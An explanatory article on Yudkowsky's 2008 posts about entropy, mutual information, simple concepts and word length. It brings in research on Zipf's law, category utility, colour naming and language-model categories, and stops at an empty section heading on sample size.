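# Yudkowsky's information-theory posts on words: entropy, mutual information, simple concepts and naive Bayes

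## The four posts, and why common things get short names

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published four linked blog posts between 22 February and 1 March 2008. They apply information theory, the mathematics of messages, to ordinary words. The posts are *Entropy, and Short Codes*; *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*; *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*; and *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*. They are the 22nd to 25th of the 28 posts in *A Human's Guide to Words*, a series on how people form concepts and how words can mislead them.

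Yudkowsky argues that people use words to send messages and to guess at properties they have not observed, and that a choice of word can make either go well or badly. The four posts try to measure how well or badly. Throughout the series, he argues against the claim "I can define a word any way I like", though he accepts that a speaker can attach a sound to any collection of things.

The posts treat probability as a degree of belief. To give something a probability of 1/8 is to expect it about as strongly as three heads in a row from a fair coin, and a person who knows more may rightly give it a different number. The posts also use the idea of thingspace, which Yudkowsky describes in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* as an imagined space with one dimension for each property, where every possible object is a point. A robin has coordinates for its mass, volume, colour, DNA and so on, and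 robins lie close together. If someone is unsure of an object's properties, their beliefs form a cloud in this space, densest where they most expect the object to be.

Yudkowsky's stock example is a barrel of factory objects, nearly all of them blue eggs or red cubes. The blue eggs, which he calls bleggs, are also furred, flexible and opaque, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. The red cubes, or rubes, are smooth, hard and translucent, don't glow, and contain palladium. A reader commenting on *Entropy, and Short Codes* wrote each object as seven symbols, a 1 or a 0 for each property. Nearly everything comes out as 1111111 or 0000000, so the single choice "blegg or rube" can usually replace all seven symbols. This occasionally causes mistakes. For example, anyone who calls a 1111110 object a blegg will wrongly report vanadium in its core.

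### Bits, entropy and code length

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely states takes three such questions, because each answer halves the number of remaining possibilities. The entropy of a system X, written H(X), is the average number of bits needed to learn its state under the best possible code.

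Things get more interesting when some states are likelier than others. Yudkowsky takes a system with four states, Y1 to Y4, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and gives them the codes 1, 01, 001 and 000. The listener first asks whether the first symbol is 1. Half the time the answer is yes and the search is over. If not, the listener asks whether the second symbol is 1, which settles the matter for Y2, and a third question separates Y3 from Y4. The average number of questions is

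(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75.

Matching the code lengths to the probabilities makes messages an eighth shorter on average than using two symbols for every state. The general formula for entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, also gives 1.75 here, because each code's length in binary symbols equals minus the base-2 logarithm of its state's probability.

The entropy exactly equals the average number of questions only because all four probabilities are powers of one half. One reader noticed that with probabilities of 3/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, the entropy is about 1.91 bits, but the best series of questions still averages 2. Coding several messages together narrows the gap. Another reader worked through a system with two states, of probability 7/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 0.54 bits, yet finding out the state of one copy takes a whole question. With two copies, asking first whether both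 are in the more probable state brings the average for the pair to 87/64 questions, or 0.68 per copy. Longer batches can bring the average per copy arbitrarily close to 0.54.

If someone tries to save a symbol by giving Y4 the code 10 instead of 000, the message 1001 becomes ambiguous. It could be 10 followed by 01, meaning Y4 then Y2, or 1 followed by 001, meaning Y1 then Y3. Yudkowsky concludes that "short words are a conserved resource".

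The Kraft inequality is the exact statement behind the phrase. Each codeword has a weight of 2^(−length), so a one-symbol codeword has weight 1/2, a two-symbol codeword 1/4 and a three-symbol codeword 1/8. If every message has only one reading, the weights add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any set of lengths that meets this limit, there is a code in which every message has only one reading.

| State | Probability | Original code | Cost | Altered code | Cost |
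|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y2 | 1/4 | 01 | 1/4 | 01 | 1/4 |
| Y3 | 1/8 | 001 | 1/8 | 001 | 1/8 |
| Y4 | 1/8 | 000 | 1/8 | 10 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1 | | 1 | | 9/8 |

Each code word uses up a share of all long strings of 0s and 1s, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. Making 1 a complete word uses up half of the strings, because half of them begin with 1. The shares in the original code add up to exactly 1, and those in the altered code add up to 1 1/8. Y4 can still have a two-symbol code if another state gets a longer one. Lengthening Y2's code from two symbols to three brings the total back to 1, but it raises the average message from 1.75 symbols to 1.875, because Y2 comes up twice as often as Y4.

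Speech and writing loosen the condition somewhat, since a pause or a space can mark where a word ends. But short words are still scarce. *Introduction to abstract entropy* explains that there are only two binary strings of one symbol, four of two symbols and eight of three, so few states can have short labels even when word endings are marked. "Conserved" is also a little too strong, because the inequality sets an upper limit and a language can stay below it.

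### Short descriptions and likely explanations

An ideal code gives a thing of probability p a length of −log₂ p, so its probability can be calculated from its length, and a thing that takes ten symbols to describe has a probability of 1/1024. Yudkowsky identifies this with Minimum Description Length, a formal version of Occam's razor. The rule is to choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest total message, L(H) + L(D|H), which is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data described with its help. With ideal codes that sum equals −log₂ [P(H) × P(D|H)], so the hypothesis with the shortest message is the most probable given the data.

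Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. If we assume the coin is fair, each toss takes one bit to record, so the full record takes 1,000 bits. If we assume it lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy of a toss is 0.47 bits and the record takes about 469. Stating the bias to the nearest thousandth adds about ten bits, so the second hypothesis takes longer to state but brings the total down to about 479 bits.

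The argument depends on which code is used to measure length, which *Entropy, and Short Codes* doesn't discuss. A code built from one set of probabilities gives short descriptions to whatever is likely under those probabilities. English gives short words to the things people often mention, which aren't necessarily the things that are likely to be true. Yudkowsky returns to this danger in item 31 of the list of 37 errors that closes the series, where he asks which sounds more plausible, "God did a miracle" or a sentence about a supernatural, universe-creating entity that temporarily suspended the laws of physics. The two claims are the same, but the first sounds simpler because "God" and "miracle" are old, common and therefore short words. They are good words by the rule in *Entropy, and Short Codes*, but it is a mistake to take their shortness as a sign that the claim itself is simple. The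 third post discusses how simplicity can properly help a learner.

### Chairs, recliners and furniture

Yudkowsky's example from real language is "chair". A recliner is a kind of chair and a chair is a kind of furniture, but people mostly say "chair". They tell a guest to sit in that chair, rarely in that recliner and never in that furniture. Psychologists call "chair" a basic-level category. People use almost all chairs, including recliners, with the same movements and for the same purpose, whereas furniture also includes beds and tables, which they use quite differently. "Chair" has one syllable, while "recliner" and "furniture" have three. Yudkowsky claims that this is no accident, and that basic-level categories tend to have short names and short nouns tend to name basic-level categories, though he acknowledges exceptions.

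Readers questioned him on this, and one asked why "chair" should be shorter than "furniture", since furniture is the larger class and hardly a rare word. The eventual answer was that code length depends on how often people need to mention a thing, not on the size of the class. Someone planning a banquet asks for sixty chairs and ten tables, not for seventy pieces of furniture. This is reasonable, but it explains only why the name is short. Explaining why people so often need a middle-level category such as "chair" requires a measure of how much people learn about a thing from knowing its category, which belongs with mutual information.

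### How closely real words follow the rule

Linguists have tested the link between word length and frequency far more thoroughly than the link between word length and basic-level categories. In 1935 the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf described what is now called Zipf's law of abbreviation, that the more often people use a word, the shorter it tends to be. Levshina (2022), in *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length*, reports that earlier researchers had tested the law on texts in 986 languages from 80 families and had found a negative correlation between frequency and length in every one. Those languages make up about 14% of the ones people speak, according to *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (2025). *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) extends the finding to speech, with length measured in time, for 46 languages from 14 families,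 so the pattern isn't just a product of spelling.

A correlation that always has the same sign may still be weak, so the next thing to know is how far languages go. Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *The optimality of word lengths*, built a score for this. They take a language's existing word lengths and word frequencies as given and ask how well the language has matched them up. The score is

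Ψ = (L_r − L) / (L_r − L_min),

where L is the actual average length of a word in running text, L_r is the average if someone dealt out the lengths at random, and L_min is the average if the commonest word had the shortest form, the next commonest the next shortest, and so on. Yudkowsky's four-state code can serve as a miniature language. Its lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, so L_r is 2.25 and L_min is 1.75. Swap the codes of Y1 and Y2, and the average becomes 2.0 and the score 0.5.

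Real languages do somewhat better than this flawed code. Petrini and colleagues found average scores of 62% and 67% for written words in two collections of texts, and 65% for the duration of spoken words. The samples included 20 languages in eight scripts and 46 spoken languages. Chinese and Japanese scored higher when word length was measured in characters than when it was measured in pen strokes.

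These figures make languages look more efficient than they are in one respect, because the score doesn't measure whether the whole stock of words could be shorter. Earlier work that Petrini and colleagues cite compared actual word lengths with those of an ideal code over the same alphabet. It put languages at about 40% of the optimum if every message must have only one reading, which means words are on average two and a half times as long as they need to be. *How (Non-)Optimal is the Lexicon?* (2021) used a model that respects spelling patterns and the way words build on one another, as "chairs" builds on "chair", and similarly found that languages are closer to no optimisation than to maximal compression. So the tendency Yudkowsky relies on is real and probably universal, but it accounts for only part of the length of words.

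A rival account holds that he picked the wrong variable. In 2011 Steven Piantadosi, Harry Tily and Edward Gibson published a study of eleven Indo-European languages in which a word's length followed its predictability in context more closely than its frequency. They measured predictability by average surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, averaged over all its occurrences. In *Reply to Reilly and Kean* (2011), they reasoned that communication is best when the number of bits per unit of time stays constant, just under what the channel can carry, so words that convey more should take longer. As a check, they found that English verbs and abstract nouns averaged 7.24 characters with an information content of 8.23, while concrete nouns averaged 5.99 characters with an information content of 7.52.

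Later studies have weakened this result. Levshina describes a reanalysis that removed misspellings and foreign words from the data, after which predictability was the better predictor of word length in only two of the eleven datasets, English and French. Her own study of seven more varied languages had mixed results. The best predictor was frequency in Finnish and Hungarian, predictability from the preceding word in Indonesian, and predictability from the following word in Arabic, Spanish and Turkish. In Arabic, longer words were more predictable from the preceding word, the opposite of the expected pattern. She attributes this to grammar. In the Arabic for "the European Union", the adjective comes second, where it is easy to guess, but it is long because it carries the definite article and a long ending.

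Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths*, also found a flaw in the theory: averaging the surprisal ignores its spread. For example, a word might have a surprisal of 2 bits in ten contexts and 24 bits in an eleventh, on a channel that carries 2 bits per letter. The mean surprisal is 4 bits, so the 2011 formula gives the word two letters. In the eleventh context, each letter would then have to carry 12 bits, six times the channel's capacity. The length that minimises the average squared deviation from capacity is seven letters, which reduces that average from 10 to about 2.9.

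After correcting the rival theory, they tested the original and corrected versions against frequency in 13 languages, using neural language models to estimate surprisal. Frequency had the smallest prediction error in every language and the highest correlation with length in every language except English. In English, the rank correlation was 0.09 for frequency and 0.21 for average surprisal, though the surprisal figure fell to 0.14 when words were split up differently. Better language models made the surprisal-based predictions worse, which suggests that the use of cruder models contributed to the 2011 result. The test used only Wikipedia text, and the derivation for the rival theory ignored more of the real constraints on words than the derivation for frequency, which may have biased the comparison. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) then corrected an error in how researchers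 extract word probabilities from language models. The correction further weakened the surprisal-based predictors of English word length, and the paper concludes in favor of Zipf.

The mathematics gives some reason to expect this. A word has the same form in every sentence, so the average length of a text is Σ p(w) × length(w), which does not depend on context. Context matters only if speakers are minimising something other than length. On present evidence, Yudkowsky's "frequent use" was the better choice for most languages.

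### Monkeys, tigers and noise

An old objection is that the law of abbreviation has nothing to do with efficiency. If a monkey hits typewriter keys at random, with 26 letters and a space bar all equally likely, any particular two-letter word will turn up 1/27 as often as any particular one-letter word, and any particular three-letter word 1/27 as often again. The monkey's words therefore follow the law even though it isn't trying to communicate. *Information content versus word length in random typing* (2012) applied this objection to Piantadosi's result.

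The usual reply is that monkeys make poor models of speakers. *Information content versus word length in natural language* (2013) points out that random typing fits the detailed statistics of real vocabularies badly, and that languages leave many short, pronounceable words unused, which a monkey would not do. Petrini and colleagues give a better answer, which is that random typing ties a word's length to the logarithm of its probability, as an optimal code does. Two of them, Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho and Christian Bentz, have proved with another colleague that random typing counts as optimal coding. A language that resembles the monkey's output is therefore efficient, whatever process produced it.

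The monkey example does show that the pattern alone cannot reveal its cause, so experiments are needed. In one that Levshina cites, people learned a small artificial language and gave the shorter forms to the more frequent meanings when they were under pressure to be both accurate and quick. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), neural networks that had to invent a code gave their most common inputs the longest messages until the researchers added a penalty for length. Common things seem to get short names only when speakers have a reason to keep messages short.

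A reader of *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* objected that even an ideal language would not minimise average message length, because some messages, such as those about tigers, are rare but urgent. The mathematics can account for this by weighting each message's probability by the harm that delay would do. If Y4 means "tiger", and each symbol of delay does eight times as much harm there as elsewhere, Y4 should get the one-symbol code, leaving the others with codes of two, three and three symbols. The average message grows from 1.75 symbols to 2.25, but the average weighted by harm falls from 4.375 to 3.125. Yudkowsky's rule still holds if "frequent" is changed to "frequent or urgent", though one can no longer infer a message's probability from the length of its code.

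Allowing for noise changes the analysis more. Another reader asked why, if short words are so valuable, a pronounceable word like "wiggin" was still free for Yudkowsky to use as his made-up name for people with green eyes and black hair. The reader answered that a language which used every short syllable could not survive mishearing, since any slip would turn one word into another. A language that can survive mishearing deliberately keeps its sum in the Kraft inequality below the limit of 1. For example, a cautious speaker might use only 000 and 111 out of the eight strings of three binary symbols, which gives a sum of 1/4, and the listener could then correct any single wrong symbol by majority vote.

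Noise is a second reason to give rare things long names. Slides from a 2025 course at Wellesley College give the example of players shouting code words for colours over an airhorn. A listener who hears nothing can guess the most common colour and will often be right, so a common colour can have a short word that is easily lost in noise, while a rare colour needs a word that is recognisable even with a syllable missing. Radio operators similarly use longer words for letters, saying "Bravo" and "Delta" because "B" and "D" sound alike through static.

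## When a group of properties deserves its own word

Short names suit the things people mention often, but which things should have names at all is a separate question. English speakers can already describe someone as green-eyed and black-haired. In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, Yudkowsky asks when such a combination is worth a single word of its own. His answer depends on how much knowing one property tells you about another.

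### Mutual information

Suppose X can be in any of eight equally likely states and Y in any of four. It takes three yes-or-no questions to find the state of X and two to find the state of Y, so if X and Y are independent, it takes five to find both. Now suppose we know that X and Y are either both odd or both even. If three questions show that X is in state 5, Y must be in state 1 or 3, and one more question is enough to find which. Starting with Y also takes four questions, two for Y and two for X.

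The saving of one question is the mutual information of X and Y, which is the average number of bits that learning one tells us about the other. It equals the two separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit.

The formula treats X and Y alike, so learning X gives us as much information about Y, on average, as learning Y gives us about X. Yudkowsky points out that this seems to clash with logic, where "all ravens are black" doesn't imply that a black thing is a raven, and he leaves the puzzle as an exercise. Suppose 1% of objects are ravens, 20% are black, and every raven is black. Learning that something is a raven raises the probability that it is black from 20% to 100%, and learning that it is black raises the probability that it is a raven from 1% to 5%. Both probabilities increase fivefold, and they end up different only because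 ravens are rarer than black things.

Yudkowsky's second example pairs Y, the four-state system from his previous post, with a two-state system, Z. Y's states have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and Z's have probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8. If the two systems were unrelated, the probability of each pair of states would be the product of the separate probabilities. In his table, some pairs depart from this, and he says he is confident that the joint entropy is lower than the sum of the separate entropies, "though I haven't actually checked". He is right. H(Y) is 1.75 bits and H(Z) is 0.954 bits, which add up to 2.704 bits, and H(Y,Z) is 2.664 bits, so the mutual information is only about 0.04 bits.

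Four of the eight pairs are exactly as probable as they would be if Y and Z were unrelated. These are the other four, with the length that an ideal code would give to each:

| Pair | Actual probability | Probability if unrelated | Bits for the pair | Bits for the two parts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1Y2 | 8/64 | 6/64 | 3.000 | 3.415 | 0.415 |
| Z1Y3 | 1/64 | 3/64 | 6.000 | 4.415 | −1.585 |
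| Z2Y2 | 8/64 | 10/64 | 3.000 | 2.678 | −0.322 |
| Z2Y3 | 7/64 | 5/64 | 3.193 | 3.678 | 0.485 |

Multiplying each saving by the pair's actual probability and adding the results gives 0.04 bits again. Mutual information is the average saving from describing two things together instead of separately.

### The test for a word

The last column of the table contains Yudkowsky's test. For any two properties A and B,

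saving = log₂ [P(A,B) / (P(A) × P(B))].

A combination of properties can have a shorter code than its parts' codes combined only if the properties occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The ratio in the brackets is also the factor by which learning A raises the probability of B, as with the ravens. So a word that shortens messages also helps people guess properties they haven't observed. Yudkowsky's example is "human". We could call Socrates a mortal featherless biped, but a single word is useful because something that talks and wears clothes is also much more likely than most things to have broad nails and to die if it drinks hemlock.

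Yudkowsky's invented word "wiggin", for a person with green eyes and black hair, shows how a word can fail to shorten a message. Suppose 10% of people have green eyes and 20% have black hair. If the traits are unrelated, 2% of people have both, and an ideal code needs 5.64 bits to describe a wiggin, whether it uses one word or two. If 4% have both, the single word needs 4.64 bits, one fewer than the two separate words. In that case, 20% of black-haired people have green eyes, compared with 10% of the whole population.

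The test assumes that the words for single properties are already efficient. In actual English, "wiggin" has two syllables and "green-eyed black-haired person" has six, so the word seems useful even at 2%. But short words are scarce, and a language that uses one for wiggins has one fewer for a combination that people need more.

Yudkowsky says that a word is more compact precisely when we can infer some of the properties from the others. This is slightly too broad, because the properties must also occur together more often than they would by chance. If only 1% of people had both green eyes and black hair, we could infer from someone's green eyes that black hair was less likely. There would be mutual information between the two, yet an ideal code for "wiggin" would be a bit longer than the combined code for its parts.

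Rare things can pass this test, although a reader complained that a language built this way would have no words for improbable things, such as albinos. Very pale skin and white hair in a young person are each rare, but they occur together far more often than they would by chance. The combination therefore deserves a word, and its rarity only means that the word should be longer.

A word can also pass if its properties are unrelated to each other but together predict another trait. Yudkowsky's example is a taste for ketchup among people with green eyes and black hair. Say 30% of people like ketchup, but 90% of wiggins do. The word doesn't shorten the description of eyes and hair, but anyone who has noticed both can make a good guess about ketchup. All three traits occur together in 1.8% of people instead of the 0.6% expected if they were independent, a saving of 1.58 bits. This could happen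 even if neither green eyes alone nor black hair alone helped predict a taste for ketchup, so checking the properties two at a time isn't enough.

WordPiece, the method that prepares text for Google's language model BERT, is usually described as using much the same ratio to build its vocabulary. In that description, it merges the two neighbouring fragments whose joint frequency is highest relative to the product of their separate frequencies.

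### Is a useless word a lie?

If green eyes and black hair are unrelated and predict nothing else, Yudkowsky writes, "the word 'wiggin' is a lie". He borrows the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners normally assume a speaker has some point, and concludes that anyone who introduces a word implies it will shorten messages or help with inference. He adds that a reader who won't call the word a lie should at least call it an error.

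In the comments on *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, reader Ben Jones tested this with an example. In his example, he collects vanadium and can carry only small rocks back to his extraction plant. Size and vanadium content are unrelated, but he calls any small rock containing vanadium a "Sparg" so that he can report finding five Spargs that day. He asked whether the word is a lie. Another reader concluded more generally that usefulness can be a reason for a word, since someone who likes red flowers may reasonably want a name for them.

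Yudkowsky replied that the relevant regularity can lie outside the rock. Someone who watches Jones coming home will notice that the rocks he carries are small and rich in vanadium far more often than rocks in general. The observer could call them Spargs for that reason, and so could Jones.

The reply works, but it weakens the test. If "Jones wants it" counts as a property, almost any word that someone finds useful will pass. The reply also blurs the difference between how often a thing occurs and how often people need to mention it. Suppose a quarter of rocks are small enough to carry and, independently, an eighth contain vanadium. Then 1 rock in 32 is a Sparg, and the word saves nothing. But suppose half of Jones's remarks are about Spargs and half about rocks in general. Of the rocks he mentions, 62.5% are small, 56.3% contain vanadium and 51.6% have both properties, compared with the 35.2%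 expected if the properties were independent. In a code suited to his conversation, the word saves 0.55 bits on every Sparg.

"Human" serves both purposes of a word, but "sparg" serves only one: it shortens Jones's messages but won't help a geologist find vanadium. "Lie" is therefore too strong, at least for a word whose definition is stated openly. The definition misleads only a listener who takes it as a claim about rocks when it reflects a fact about Jones.

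### Which dimensions, and what distances?

Yudkowsky ends the post by advising people to draw boundaries around "concentrations of unusually high probability density in Thingspace". One reader asked how anyone could find a concentration without first deciding how to measure distance. In a straight line, the point (2, 2, 2) is closer to (1, 1, 1) than (4, 1, 1) is, at 1.73 units against 3. If distance means the sum of the differences along each axis, both are 3 units away. Straight-line distance makes sense for positions in a room, but less so if the axes are energy use, weight and number of copies of a gene.

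Yudkowsky answered that some ways of drawing boundaries don't need distances. For those that do, he described a "standard cheap trick" of rescaling every dimension so that its standard deviation is 1, which he admitted was ad hoc. A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, a 2012 discussion of the post, preferred to set the full range of each dimension to 1, and said other choices would be just as arbitrary.

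The objection is a bigger problem for the slogan than for the test. Measuring mass in grams instead of kilograms changes the density at every point, but it changes P(A,B) and P(A) × P(B) by the same factor. Their ratio stays the same, so no choice of units can make unrelated properties related. The ratio doesn't determine which properties to compare, however.

Zack Davis took up that problem in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts. Dolphins cluster with fish by fins, body shape and habitat, and with other mammals by anatomy and ancestry. Both clusters are real, and they lie in different subspaces of thingspace. Which one matters depends on what we want to predict, but once we have chosen that, the data determine where the boundary goes. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), he adds that the sailors' category may have been good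 enough for sailors, but people have since learned many more ways in which dolphins resemble monkeys and horses.

Davis also gives a numerical example of how goals can matter. Someone has to guess a number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and may first learn either whether it is even or whether it is above 4.5. Each answer carries exactly one bit, so counting bits gives no reason to prefer either. With no information, the best guess has an average squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is even reduces this only to 5, while learning whether it is above 4.5 reduces it to 1.25. The second answer is therefore much better for anyone who wants to be roughly right, though the first would be better for someone who needs to split objects into pairs.

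### The case for categories made for people

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended a more permissive view in "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories", a 2014 essay. He imagines King Solomon with one ministry for sea creatures and another for land animals. Whales belong with the first, whatever their anatomy, because dealing with them takes ships and sailors. Alexander argues that a biologist who told Solomon he had made a factual mistake would be wrong. He compares categories to national borders. *Borders Are Subjective* quotes his remark that some borders would be much stupider than others, but "they would not be false".

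Alexander applied this to gender, arguing that people may reasonably classify transgender men and women by the gender they identify with because this prevents a good deal of suffering. Davis disagreed. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, he explains that he wrote his 2019 essay as a reply to Alexander without naming him. He thinks such claims need support from the facts, and that nobody can make them true by definition.

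Despite their quarrel, the two agree that good categories depend on purposes and that categories can be bad. A reader's comment under *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others* gives an example that fits both views. Indian astronomers counted nine moving bodies in the sky: the Sun, the Moon, the five visible planets, and the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. This list is sensible for predicting eclipses but poor for discovering how planets move.

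Davis and Alexander mainly disagree about purposes other than prediction. Davis holds that moving a boundary for the sake of kindness or profit makes predictions worse, and that people who do so often want others to predict badly. Alexander's best reply is that a category can serve several purposes at once, and that nobody is deceived if everyone knows where the boundary is. If the new boundary does predict less well, Yudkowsky's mathematics supports Davis's view that moving it has a drawback. But the mathematics can't settle whether the benefits outweigh that drawback, so it doesn't refute Alexander's argument that they can.

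### Why people say "chair"

Psychologists had a measure of how well categories predict properties long before the posts. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, developed an idea that they had first presented in 1985, which they call category utility. It is the improvement in someone's ability to guess an object's features on learning that it belongs to category c:

CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²],

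where the sum runs over the features f. The squares come from an assumption about how people guess. If 60% of newspapers have a picture on the cover, people will guess "picture" about 60% of the time, and a guess of "picture" will be made and be right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases. Among tabloids the figure is 90%, which gives 81%. If a third of newspapers are tabloids, the category is worth 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36) = 0.15. All tabloids use black ink, but so do all other newspapers, so the ink adds nothing. Replacing the squares with the p log p terms of entropy gives a measure of information that ranks categories almost identically.

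This explains why people so often need a middle-level word such as "chair", which code length did not explain. Very broad categories are common, but their members share few features. Very narrow ones allow confident guesses, but they seldom apply and add little to what we can already guess from the middle level. To test this, Corter and Gluck used lists of features that people had given for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. Each set had one broad category, three middle-level (or "basic-level") ones and six narrow ones. In furniture, the basic level scored 1.54 on average, against 0.84 for the narrow categories and 0 for furniture itself. All nine basic-level categories scored higher than the categories above and below them.

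That result is partly built in, because the broad category was the whole population in each test, so knowing that something belonged to it gave no information. When Corter and Gluck added an invented rival to each broad category, the basic level scored highest in only five cases out of nine. It still did so for all three pieces of furniture, but "fruit" now scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". The invented rivals shared no features with the original categories, which exaggerated how distinctive the broad categories were. When fruit and its rival were allowed to share two features, "apple" and "peach" scored highest again.

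Experiments with made-up categories avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody has seen the words before. In one experiment that Corter and Gluck reanalysed, people learned names for 16 drawings of fictitious tools, then judged whether a drawing matched a name. They took 678 milliseconds at the middle level, 723 at the narrow level and 879 at the broad level. Category utility was also highest at the middle level. Corter and Gluck warn that category utility gives every feature equal weight and isn't a theory of how people learn categories.

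### Colour words as compression

Yudkowsky exempts "very primitive words, like 'red'" from his rule because they name raw experience instead of bundling properties. Yet colour words have become the standard case for measuring whether a vocabulary is efficient. Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby published the central study in 2018, using data on how speakers of English and of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 colour chips.

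Their method, which *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes before extending it to words for relatives, uses mutual information twice. A speaker sees a colour U, but perception is imprecise, so what they have in mind is a meaning M, a small cloud of probability around that colour. They then choose a word W. The complexity of the vocabulary is I(M;W), the information about the meaning that the word has to carry. Its informativeness is I(W;U), the information a listener gets about the colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

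I(M;W) − β × I(W;U),

where β says how much precision is worth. A language with a single colour word would have no complexity and tell listeners nothing, and one with a word for every shade would be precise and very costly.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real languages lie close to the best possible trade-off. Researchers have since applied the method to pronouns, tense, and words like "this" and "that", according to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026). This work is good evidence that vocabularies respond to the pressures Yudkowsky describes, even where there are no obvious gaps between clusters. But each value of β has its own best vocabulary, so a language with four colour words and one with eleven can both be efficient. The mathematics rules out most ways of dividing up colours but doesn't pick a single correct one.

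### Do language models divide the world as people do?

Language models learn from text how words relate, so researchers can check whether the models form categories similar to people's. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with data from classic psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The study included only models whose internal representations researchers can inspect, which excluded the leading commercial systems. The team used an algorithm to cluster each model's representations of the items, then compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

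The models did much worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models the correlation between human typicality ratings and the model's measure of similarity was below 0.2. *Beyond a Bag of Features*, a follow-up from August 2026, looks for typicality by breaking the models' internal states into many separate features and ranking the members of each category by how many features they share.

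Shani and colleagues also scored the categories for efficiency by adding the information a category carries about its members to the members' average squared distance from its centre. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories every time. The team concludes that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance and allow flexible reasoning.

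The first half of that conclusion needs qualifying. The k-means clustering algorithm works by minimising squared distances from each cluster's centre, so its clusters had a large advantage over categories that nobody designed for that purpose. The score also depends on the choice of distance, and a different one might rank the categories differently. The study didn't measure flexibility in people. It found no significant correlation between a model's efficiency score and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so categories that are compact by this measure don't seem to make a model more capable.

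## Why a learner must favour simple concepts

Yudkowsky's rule about dense regions of thingspace doesn't limit how complicated a boundary can be. Someone could draw a wildly irregular boundary around exactly the objects they have seen and enclose a very dense region. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, he explains why such a boundary is useless for prediction. He draws on machine learning, where a concept is a rule that accepts some possible examples and rejects the rest. Conceptspace, the set of all possible concepts over a given set of possible examples, is far larger than thingspace.

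### Good days for tennis

The post adapts an example from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. A learner has to work out which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the air temperature, humidity and wind have two values each, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. The learner sees three of them:

| Day | Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Good for tennis? |
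|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Yes |
| 2 | Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | No |
| 3 | Sunny | Warm | High | Weak | Yes |

Suppose the learner considers only concepts that, for each attribute, either require one value or leave it open. For example, {Sunny, ?, High, ?} accepts all sunny, humid days, whatever the temperature and wind. There are four options for the sky and three for each of the other attributes, which makes 108 concepts. The concept that rejects every day brings the total to 109.

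The textbook algorithm keeps track of the concepts that still fit by recording only the most specific and the most general ones. It starts with the concept that rejects everything and the concept that accepts everything. Day 1 is good, so the most specific concept becomes {Sunny, Warm, High, Strong}, which accepts only that day. Day 2 is bad, so the most general concept must shrink just enough to reject it while still accepting day 1. It can become either {Sunny, ?, ?, ?} or {?, Warm, ?, ?}. Day 3 is good and differs from day 1 only in its wind, so the most specific concept becomes {Sunny, Warm, High, ?}.

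Over the three days, the number of concepts that fit falls from 109 to 16, then 12, then 6. All six exclude any day that is neither sunny nor warm, which settles 7 of the 21 unseen days. Each of the other 14 falls under some of the six concepts but not all. A warm, sunny day with normal humidity falls under three of them.

This format leaves out some reasonable concepts, such as "sunny or warm", which also fits all three days. Without the restriction, a concept could be any list of good days. Each of the 24 days could be on or off the list, so there would be 2^24 = 16,777,216 concepts. The three observations would eliminate more than 14 million of them, leaving 2^21, or about 2.1 million. But exactly half of the remaining lists would include any given unseen day, because for every list that includes it there is another that differs only in leaving it out. The learner would therefore still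 know nothing about the other 21 days.

The learner with 109 concepts can make predictions because it has an inductive bias, a preference for some concepts over others that fit the data equally well. This bias matters more as the number of attributes grows. Forty yes-or-no attributes give 2^40 possible examples, about 1.1 trillion, and 2^(2^40) concepts, a number with about 331 billion digits. Picking out one of these concepts takes 1.1 trillion bits, but only 63.4 bits if the learner considers only concepts that fix each attribute or leave it open, since there are about 3^40 of them. This restriction rules out almost all concepts before the learner sees any examples, which is why Yudkowsky writes that learning "is nearly all inductive bias".

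### How many examples are enough?

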